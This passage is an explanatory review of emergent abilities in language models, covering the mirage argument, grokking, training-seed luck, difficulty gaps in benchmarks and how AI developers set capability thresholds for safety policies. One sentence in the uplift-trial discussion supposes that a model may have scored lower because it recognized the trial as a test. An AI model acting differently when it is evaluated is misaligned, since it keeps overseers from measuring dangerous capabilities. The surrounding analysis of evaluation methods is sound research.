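This doesn't refute the mirage argument. Wei and Barak consider the chance of getting a whole task right, which is what a user notices, while Schaeffer and colleagues consider the chance of getting each token right, which is closer to what changed in the model. Barak's point matters for predicting what a new model will do, since a smooth curve gives no warning if nobody can identify it in advance.

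### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests cause the mirage argument particular trouble, and some of the evidence comes from its own lead author. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the scores of five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each stage of the calculation:

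1. Start with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if that share is larger than any other option's.

At each stage they measured how closely each question's result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation at the first stage was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The second stage left the ranking of models unchanged. After the third, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the final mark reduced that share further. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, did not restore the correlation.

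Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option 40%. If the remaining 60% is split evenly over three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model is right. If one wrong option gets all 60%, the model is wrong. As models grow, the correct answer usually becomes more probable, but so do the wrong ones, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing plausible answers. For any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out when averaged over many questions.

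This partly supports both sides. The first step of the mirage argument holds, since the probability of the correct answer did rise smoothly with compute. The metric also distorts the results, as the second step requires. But the probability of the correct answer is a poor measure of whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is what the test is for. Du and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, who had found that the probability of correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The wrong options had been gaining probability too, and the two diverged only near the end of training. A measure of the gap between them would have stayed flat for most of training and then risen.

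### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues also looked for thresholds directly. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

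The researchers repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. Until the loss fell to about the same level, the probability of the correct option stayed flat and the Brier score didn't drop below 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. So the threshold on these tests doesn't come from marking each answer as simply right or wrong.

However, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores rising gradually past the threshold. Their results support the claim that some abilities are absent up to a certain point, but not the claim that they arrive all at once. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer would have to train models past their own threshold to find it.

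It is also unclear whether the models learn the subject matter at that point or how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The same models' scores rose smoothly on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a similar format, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. Du and colleagues think the exam questions are harder because they require knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

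### Abrupt learning inside networks

Some networks do seem to change suddenly, at least during training. The best-known case is grokking. Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, in experiments reviewed in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025). The networks soon got all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples jumped to nearly perfect.

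A network may be improving gradually even when its error and loss both drop abruptly. Barak describes an experiment on parity, in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the relevant digits is no help, because the last one can always flip the answer. Error and loss both dropped abruptly during training, but the network's weights on the relevant digits had been growing gradually. Nanda and colleagues found similar hidden progress in networks that grok.

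Parity is a problem for both sides of the debate. The mirage argument suggests replacing accuracy with loss, but that wouldn't have removed the jump. Yet the network's weights had changed gradually, and no way of scoring its answers would have revealed this.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden learning in the open Pythia language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence with the correct next token. The probability it gave that token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs of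 the smaller models never did.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Some attention heads, which had spread their attention almost evenly, began to pick out the tokens needed to copy the sequence. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version could do most of the task. This intervention is stronger evidence than a curve because it shows what the earlier version lacked.

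The answer was a single token and the measure was a probability, so neither a long answer nor a cut-off can explain the result. The mirage argument could still apply, because probability is itself a curved function of loss, and a steady fall in loss looks sudden when converted. The researchers' artificial tasks partly answer this objection. They trained a small network to work out 16 output digits, each from three input digits. The loss itself stayed level for long periods and then dropped, each time because the network had learned the rule for one more digit. When they steered the network's attention to the correct digits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

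Hong and Hong's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found a sudden change in the average length of its words and in how many were real. The loss curve showed no such change. But a word counts as real only if every character is right, so this may be another case of all-or-nothing scoring.

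All these jumps occur within a training run, whereas the 2022 claim compared models of different sizes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) offers a reason why size itself could matter. The task is to follow a chain of references, such as "Bob lives with Alice, Charlie lives with Bob", to its end. Under simplifying assumptions about how attention moves information, each layer can at most triple the number of tokens whose information reaches the final position. A chain of D links therefore needs at least log₃(2D) layers. By this bound, three layers might be enough for 13 links, but 14 links need four. A three-layer network would then lack the ability to follow 14 links whichever metric was used.

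Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It proves that real thresholds are possible, but large language models have dozens of layers, so short chains are well within the bound. In Muşat's experiments, the training data mattered at least as much as the number of layers. Networks with one to eight layers all failed on chains of three links when they had to predict only the end of the chain. They learned longer chains when they also had to predict each link along the way.

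### Luck between training runs

Developers usually train one model at each size because training is expensive, so a jump between two sizes could result from luck in one of the runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs at each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data.

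At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method of adding that worked on longer numbers and one of networks that had not. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly once successes outnumbered failures. The same family of models could appear to improve steadily or to jump suddenly, depending on the seed.

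For example, suppose 40% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and a developer trains one model of each size. In 36% of cases, the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which would look like an emergent ability. In 16%, the opposite happens, which would look like an ability lost through growth. In the other 48%, both models succeed or both fail, so nothing seems to change. In every case, the underlying chance of success rises by the same 20 percentage points.

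When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, the runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring didn't cause the clusters. This contradicts the idea that continuous metrics will always smooth out a jump. The results also fit poorly with the view that abilities unlock at a particular size. Successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most runs didn't succeed until the networks were considerably larger. A developer who did only one run per size would therefore probably have overestimated the threshold.

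To see whether the same thing happens in a pretrained language model, the researchers erased the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. With more than 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss and was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). A model three times as large had no failures at 10%.

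Random guessing on MMLU earns 25%, so the models near zero weren't giving valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply in the required format. That is a real difference, but a reader who saw scores of 0% and 30% might easily mistake it for a difference in knowledge. Retraining part of a small model is also only a stand-in for training a large one from scratch many times.

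### What follows from a jump

Suppose a benchmark score goes from 5% to 60% between one model and the next. Steady improvement under an all-or-nothing scoring rule could produce that jump, but so could a skill the new model acquired suddenly or an unlucky training run for the old one. The jump is about equally likely in each case, so a reader who sees only the scores has little reason to prefer one explanation and can't infer that the model suddenly improved at the underlying steps.

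The fourth step of the mirage argument removes a piece of evidence for sudden change, but it doesn't show that there was no sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues said in 2023 that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the reported ones were likely to be a mirage. A smooth score doesn't rule out sudden change either. If a benchmark tests hundreds of skills and a model learns each of them suddenly but at a different time, the average will rise steadily.

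To get further, researchers need evidence beyond the score. Alpay and Alakkad would count a jump as evidence of a real discontinuity if it appeared in the continuous measure itself, with every cut-off removed. The Pythia runs nearly meet this standard, and the artificial tasks of Baherwani and colleagues meet it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The survey leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

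The scoring rule may explain sudden jumps on some tasks and not others. It is a good explanation for GPT-3's arithmetic, because the same answers gave a smooth curve under another metric and accuracy fell as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. On MMLU, the threshold persists under continuous measures, and learning the answer format probably accounts for part of it. For copying a sequence, researchers have found the attention patterns that a model acquires when its performance jumps.

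## Gaps in the difficulty of test items

A test of only one-step questions can still show a plateau followed by a jump if there is a wide gap in difficulty between its items. Suppose half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10, each item follows the item response curve, and a developer's models gain two units of capability every year. A model of capability 4 passes 98.2% of the easy items and 0.2% of the hard ones, and scores 49.2%. A year later, a model of capability 6 passes 99.8% of the easy items and 1.8% of the hard ones, and scores 50.8%.

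The table compares this test with one whose items all have difficulty 5, and with one that has one item at each whole-number difficulty from 0 to 10.

| Capability | Half at 0, half at 10 | All at 5 | Evenly spaced from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 44% | 5% | 23% |
| 4 | 49% | 27% | 41% |
| 6 | 51% | 73% | 59% |
| 8 | 56% | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 99% | 91% |

On the two-cluster test, progress seems to stall in the third year and speed up again in the fifth, though the models improved at the same rate throughout. A sixth year would bring the score to 94%. If the test had 100 items, chance alone would make two runs of the same model differ by about a point, so an evaluator could easily miss the third year's gain of 1.6 points.

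An item raises the score fastest when its difficulty is close to the model's capability. The chance of passing an item, p, grows at a rate of p × (1 − p) per unit of capability. That is 25 percentage points per unit for an item exactly at the model's level, about 10 points for an item two units away and less than 2 points for an item four units away. When the model's capability is midway between the clusters in the two-cluster test, every item is five units away, and the score rises by only 0.7 points per unit. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* picks items close to each model's estimated capability for the same reason.

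### Items of nearly equal difficulty

When all the items have difficulty 5, raising capability from 4 to 6 adds 46 points to the score. The same models would seem to have made a breakthrough on this test in the same year that they stalled on the other.

In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke describe a trade-off in choosing how hard to make each question. If a designer makes 1,000 questions about equally hard, the test will detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of capability. If the designer varies their difficulty, the test covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

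A sudden gain may also come from a single skill. FrontierMath has 300 problems, so a 20-point jump means 60 more solved. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that the score doesn't show whether mathematical ability accelerated generally or the model gained one new skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, saw many similar items go from mostly failed to mostly solved at once on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition. They sorted the problems into four tiers of difficulty. On the medium tier, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an accuracy of about 10%, while models built on it reached about 90% after training on about 1,000 worked solutions in the long, self-checking style of DeepSeek's R1. On the hard tier, accuracy rose slowly with more training data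 and levelled off at about 65%. However, the researchers had sorted the problems partly by how these same models performed. A problem that the trained models could solve and the original couldn't was likely to be placed in the medium tier, so some of the gain there comes from the sorting.

Scores can plateau even when a test has items at the model's level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty on six tasks where scores had jumped. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose and then fell, while scores on hard questions tended to fall and then rise. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on easy questions began to rise again, and the total then rose sharply.

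### The largest gap as a blind spot

Sun and colleagues, whose formula for the score appeared earlier, described these gaps mathematically in October 2026. They place every item on a line from 0 to 1 by difficulty and treat the test as a distribution over that line, with a weight of 1/n on each of its n items. The score is the average pass rate over this distribution, so the difference in score between two models is the average difference in their pass rates at the items' positions. Differences in pass rate at difficulties between those positions don't affect the score.

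A coverage gap is a stretch of the line with no items. If z₁ to zₙ are the items' positions in order, the largest gap, G, is the largest of the distances

z₁ − 0, z₂ − z₁, …, zₙ − zₙ₋₁, 1 − zₙ

Now suppose that training raises a model's pass rate by at least some fixed amount over a stretch of difficulty of width w. An evaluator runs every item k times before training and k times after, then uses a statistical test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that G is the boundary between two cases:

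- If w is no greater than G, no such test can guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting the gain, however large k is.
- If w is greater than G, the guaranteed chance of detection approaches 100% as k grows.

In the proof of the first case, a model passes 40% of the time at every level of difficulty, and training raises this to 90% only inside the largest gap. No item lies there, so the model still passes every item 40% of the time. The results before and after training therefore have the same distribution as they would if nothing had changed, and no analysis of them can detect the gain more often than it would report a gain when there was none.

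In the second case, any stretch wider than the largest gap must contain at least one item. The evaluator can measure the pass rate on that item as precisely as necessary, but this can take many runs. With n items, k runs and a false-alarm rate of α, the test in the proof gives an alarm when any item's pass rate rises by more than √(2 ln(n/α)/k). For 30 items and a 5% false-alarm rate, this threshold is 63 points with 32 runs and 11 points with 1,000 runs. The evaluator also has to check items separately, because a gain on one item out of 30 adds at most 3.3 points to the total.

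### Gains that spread to neighbouring items

The theorem describes the worst case. Real training is unlikely to raise a model's pass rate at one edge of a gap and drop it back to its old level at the other. Sun and colleagues' own method of estimating difficulty rules this out, because it uses an item response curve on which a more capable model is more likely to pass each item. On such a curve, a gap can make a gain hard to see but can't hide it completely.

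Experiments suggest that training on items of one difficulty mostly helps with items of similar difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the items of six benchmarks by difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were usually largest in the neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some turned into losses. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest items made a model worse at easy ones.

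A gain inside a narrow gap would therefore probably show up in part on the items on either side of it. But losses elsewhere could cancel this out in the total score. Fine-tuning on a tenth of a benchmark is also much narrower than developers' usual training, so ordinary gains may spread further.

### Gaps in 25 benchmarks

To measure these gaps, Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction following and agentic work. For 21 of them, they ran 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with 4 to 32 attempts per item. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 leading closed models per benchmark. They fitted an item response model to the passes and failures, then rescaled the difficulties so the easiest item in each benchmark was 0 and the hardest was 1.

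In eight benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of this range. The last column of the table shows what the largest gap would be on average if the same number of items fell at random along the range. For n items, this average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)/m, where m = n − 1 is the number of spaces between them.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Largest gap with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
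| AMC 2023 | 40 | 21.7% | 11% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 17.9% | 14% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 16.5% | 3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 15.8% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 14.9% | 9% |
| BBH logical deduction, 5 objects | 250 | 12.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 11.9% | 14% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 11.3% | 10% |

Six of the eight tests have 50 items or fewer, and tests that small necessarily have wide gaps in difficulty. The five largest gaps together cover 50% of the difficulty range in AIME 2024 and 49% in AIME 2025. With 30 items, they would cover 46% on average if the items were placed at random and 17% if they were evenly spaced, so the AIME problems are spaced about as unevenly as chance would make them.

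Sun and colleagues reply that a gap still counts even if it is expected. This is fair, since developers use AIME to monitor training whatever the cause of its gaps. HumanEval and the logical deduction test are stronger evidence that designers leave gaps that benchmark size alone doesn't explain. Across all the benchmarks, the largest gap was typically 3.85 times as wide as random placement would produce. But this ratio can be high even when the gap is small. ScienceQA's ratio was 18.8, but with 4,241 items, its largest gap covers only 4.5% of the range.

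Even AIME 2024's largest gap may be too narrow to produce a plateau. If its problems span ten units of capability, that gap is 1.8 units wide, and a model in the middle of it would pass about 71% of problems at the lower edge and 29% at the upper edge. Both pass rates would still rise quickly as capability increased. The gap would have to be several times wider to flatten the score as in the two-cluster example.

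The study also found that test items were crowded together at some levels of difficulty. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. The researchers removed items from crowded stretches of eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking by average score on the other seven. Agreement improved for five benchmarks and stayed the same for three. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but more than half of this improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

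### How well a dozen models can locate an item

All these gaps depend on estimates of difficulty, mostly from 12 models. When Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, so no single model determines the result, but a different dozen might give different difficulties. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that rerunning a model reduces noise without adding an independent test-taker, and that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

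The gaps can also have large errors even when the correlation is high, because each gap depends on just two neighbouring items. Sun and colleagues put the uncertainty in the largest gap (one standard deviation) at 1.7 to 4.1% of the range, depending on the benchmark, so the true largest gaps for AIME 2026 and CORE-Bench Hard could easily be below 10%.

The method may create some gaps itself. In the simple item response model, if every model makes the same number of attempts, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many attempts pass. HumanEval's items had 48 attempts each (four by each of 12 models), so the estimates can take only 49 values, apart from small computational errors. These values are furthest apart at the ends of the scale, where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. If HumanEval's largest gap is near one end, part of it could come from too few attempts.

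Using more models would help in estimating question difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used answers from 1,000 open models to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 questions. Estimates from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. However, many of the models were closely related, so this agreement may overstate how well the estimates apply to new kinds of model.

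Designers can't avoid the problem by asking people how hard the questions are. Kordi and colleagues used results from more than 4,000 models per benchmark and found that most human measures of difficulty had little correlation with difficulty for models. A set of problems that gets steadily harder for students could still have wide gaps in difficulty for AI systems.

### One line for every skill

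A single scale of difficulty may also not fit all the items. A model that is good at algebra and poor at geometry may pass a hard algebra problem and fail an easier geometry one. Performance on two items at the same point on the scale could then improve with different kinds of training, and a range filled with algebra problems would still be a gap for anyone measuring progress in geometry.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the results of two Gemini 3 models on FrontierMath, whose designers divided the problems into tiers of difficulty. One model solved about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. The ranking may reverse partly because the tiers reflect how difficult the problems are for people.

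Other evidence supports a single line as a good approximation. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and their ability on the rest. Still, a statistical model that gave each AI model two abilities predicted answers better than one that gave it a single ability. Someone who chose the 50 AI models with the highest total scores would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

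Sun and colleagues tried fitting two and three dimensions of ability to 15 of their smaller benchmarks, but almost none of the fits gave stable estimates, so they kept a single dimension, which did. With so few models, though, the failure of the more complicated fits is weak evidence that only one ability matters.

### Adding items to the gaps

Sun and colleagues' remedy, called BenchFill, creates new items for the widest gaps by rewriting existing ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) had found that language models give poor control over difficulty when simply asked to write test questions, so BenchFill measures each attempt and tries again:

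1. Take the midpoint of a gap as the target, and find the four items closest to it in difficulty.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each of them into four new versions, with up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties as a guide.
3. Discard versions with wrong answers, using another model as the judge.
4. Give the rest to the models that supplied the original difficulty estimates, and place each new item on the same scale.
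5. Add the new items to the pool and repeat, for up to eight rounds.

Human experts then check the version closest to the target. One original problem asked how many white rooks could share an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black ones if rooks attacked only the opposite colour. The new version used a 9 × 9 board and seven black rooks, which raised the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

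Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39%, with an average of 33%. Perfect placement would have reduced it by 35%. Rewriting the same number of items without the feedback reduced it by 18%.

These figures show that BenchFill can produce items of a target difficulty, as measured on its own scale. The researchers also tested whether the new items reveal progress that the old ones miss. They fine-tuned three models, each to improve at difficulties around a gap in one of the AIME tests, and ran every problem 32 times before and after fine-tuning. On the original 30 problems, average accuracy rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, and none of these gains was distinguishable from chance. With one BenchFill problem added to each test, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically detectable. When the added problem was made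 without the feedback, none of the gains was detectable.

Nearly all of the extra gain came from the added problems. Judging from the averages, the number of passes on them rose by 23, 27 and 32 out of 32. In the last case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from never solving the new problem to always solving it, while its accuracy on the other 30 hardly changed. If only difficulty mattered, problems of similar difficulty would also have shown such a large gain. The training may instead have taught the model to solve one particular type of problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to add several problems to the same gap, each on a different topic.

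## Pass marks and safety thresholds on a total score

The table is for a hypothetical exam with 100 independent questions of equal difficulty and a pass mark of 70. Its middle column gives each model's capability relative to question difficulty, in the units of the item response curve.

| Expected score | Capability minus difficulty | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.85 | almost nil |
| 60 | 0.41 | 2.5% |
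| 65 | 0.62 | 17% |
| 70 | 0.85 | 55% |
| 75 | 1.10 | 90% |

When a model's expected score rises from 30 to 60, its capability increases by 1.25 units and its chance of passing by 2.5 percentage points. Another 0.7 units of capability raise its expected score to 75 and its chance of passing by a further 87 percentage points.

On a longer exam, a model's chance of passing rises more steeply as its average score crosses the pass mark. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 700, a model that averages 65% passes about once in 2,000 sittings, while one that averages 75% hardly ever fails.

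A model can also pass early by luck. A model with an expected score of 65 passes 17% of the time, but if its developer runs the exam five times and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 61%. Passing also doesn't prove that the model can do the job. In the Communications of the ACM article *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that language models can pass a bar exam but would fail at practising law.

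"Human level" is a pass mark too, set at the score of some group of people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts score about 22%. GPT-4o scored about 30% in August 2024 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026. Both models scored above the experts, so a pass/fail result at expert level would not have shown the gain of 22 points between them.

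### The lesson from schools

In Communications of the ACM, Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the mirage paper, imagines 100 basketball players who each take 100 three-point shots. If one player makes 90 and the rest fall just short, 1% of the players reach a 90% cut-off, although the average player makes about 88% of the shots. If three players who made 89 shots each make one more, the number who reach the cut-off rises from one to four, while the group's average rises by 0.03 percentage points.

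American schools had this problem on a large scale under the No Child Left Behind Act, which judged them by the percentage of pupils who scored above a cut-off for "proficiency". Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticized this statistic because its trends depend on where the cut-off lies. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a fifth of a standard deviation. The share of proficient pupils rises from 50% to 58% if the cut-off is at the old average, but only from 7% to 10% if it is one and a half standard deviations higher.

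The cut-off also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose that group A starts one standard deviation ahead of group B, and that everyone in both groups then improves by half a standard deviation. The true gap stays the same, but the gap in pass rates does not:

| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the starting midpoint | 93%, then 98% | 69%, then 84% | 24 points, then 14 |
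| One standard deviation above it | 31%, then 50% | 7%, then 16% | 24 points, then 34 |

Group B seems to be catching up if the cut-off is low, but seems to be falling behind if it is high. The same could happen in a comparison of open and closed AI models that counts how many professional exams each group passes.

In real school results, proficiency rates and average scores have sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one set of results from Education Week (2008), the proficiency rate rose by 3 points in third grade and 9.5 points in fifth grade, but fell by 0.9 points in eighth grade even though the average score there went up. *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap* (Eduwonkette, 2008) describes two groups whose gap in proficiency rates narrowed by 5 points while their gap in average scores widened from 28 to 30.

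States also disagree about where to set the pass mark. According to Bellwether's *Proficiency Confusion*, an eighth-grader with a given level of mathematical ability would count as proficient in six US states and territories but not in others. AI companies' danger thresholds differ similarly. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much extra harm to expect. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

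### Low scores as evidence of inability

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold describes a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, and in most of them the developer tests its model and checks the results against these thresholds.

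A low score can then justify a release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company deems a model that has reached none of its levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A severe attack requires a certain ability.
2. The test requires the same ability, or an easier one that the attack depends on.
3. The model scored low although the evaluators tried to bring out its best performance.
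4. The model therefore lacks the ability, and will still lack it when the next test comes round.

This is a good argument when a model fails badly at something much easier than the attack. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses won't guide anyone through a laboratory procedure. It is weakest when the score is just below the cut-off. (The third step depends on elicitation, which is a separate difficulty.)

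One of the cyber tests that Anterola and colleagues rely on is a practice corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes the whole attack in 20% of attempts. If mistakes are independent, the p^k formula gives these results:

| Accuracy per step | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |

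The models with 90% and 95% accuracy are both below the line, but the second will cross it with one more point of accuracy. An evaluator can also miss a crossing by chance. If the 96% model gets 20 attempts, the model will succeed fewer than four times, and so appear to be below the line, in about one evaluation out of six.

The danger itself can have a threshold if an attack depends on one difficult stage. Suppose a plan has six stages, and a model's user has a 90% chance of getting through each of five stages but only a 5% chance at the other. The whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If a better model raises the chance at the hard stage to 50%, the plan succeeds about 30% of the time. Anterola and colleagues describe biological weapons in these terms. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but physical barriers and hands-on laboratory skill still limit the chance of success.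 They consider the reassurance from these barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption", because laboratory automation and biological design tools are eroding them. Attackers may also have several routes through a stage, so multiplying the chances for a single route underestimates the risk.

### When the results are close to the line

Anthropic's uplift trials compare how well people plan a biological task with and without a model's help. Anterola and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful.

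The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The later model may also have performed worse because it recognized the trial as a test. A result of 1.97 is therefore very weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the general problem when it rewrote its safety policy in February. It said that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had crossed them, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time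 they finish.

A stronger argument, from early 2026, is that tests able to put an upper limit on AI capability are running out. A test can set such a limit only while the best models still fail a substantial part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 80% of the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons, so few tasks remained to show what it couldn't do. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours.

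Opus 4.6 also reached the top of Anthropic's tests for the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold partly because 16 of its own researchers, when asked, said it could not replace an entry-level remote colleague. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy updates that ruling out this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

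Harder tests can restore the upper limit, but they are expensive. An evaluator who added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and timed two people on each, would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work. By the time the tests are ready, the models may already be able to pass them. This argument implies that if progress continues at its current pace, then by the middle of 2027 no benchmark built in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

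That prediction is only about benchmark scores. Companies can also use studies of people working with the models, expert surveys, and outside auditors with access to internal information. But the studies are slow, the experts may not know the latest models, and the public has to trust the auditors.

### How much margin a threshold needs

A developer can allow for sudden gains by setting a warning threshold below the danger threshold. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. Suppose the danger threshold is completing 20% of attacks on the 32-step network, which corresponds to an error rate of 4.9% per step. If the error rate falls with the square root of scale, as in the earlier example of multi-step tasks, a model trained at one-sixth of the scale makes errors on 12% of steps and completes only 1.7% of attacks. The warning threshold therefore has to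 be 1.7%. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts at that level has a 71% chance of seeing no successes.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that a threshold effect would undermine.

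The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives no numerical margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated AI research.

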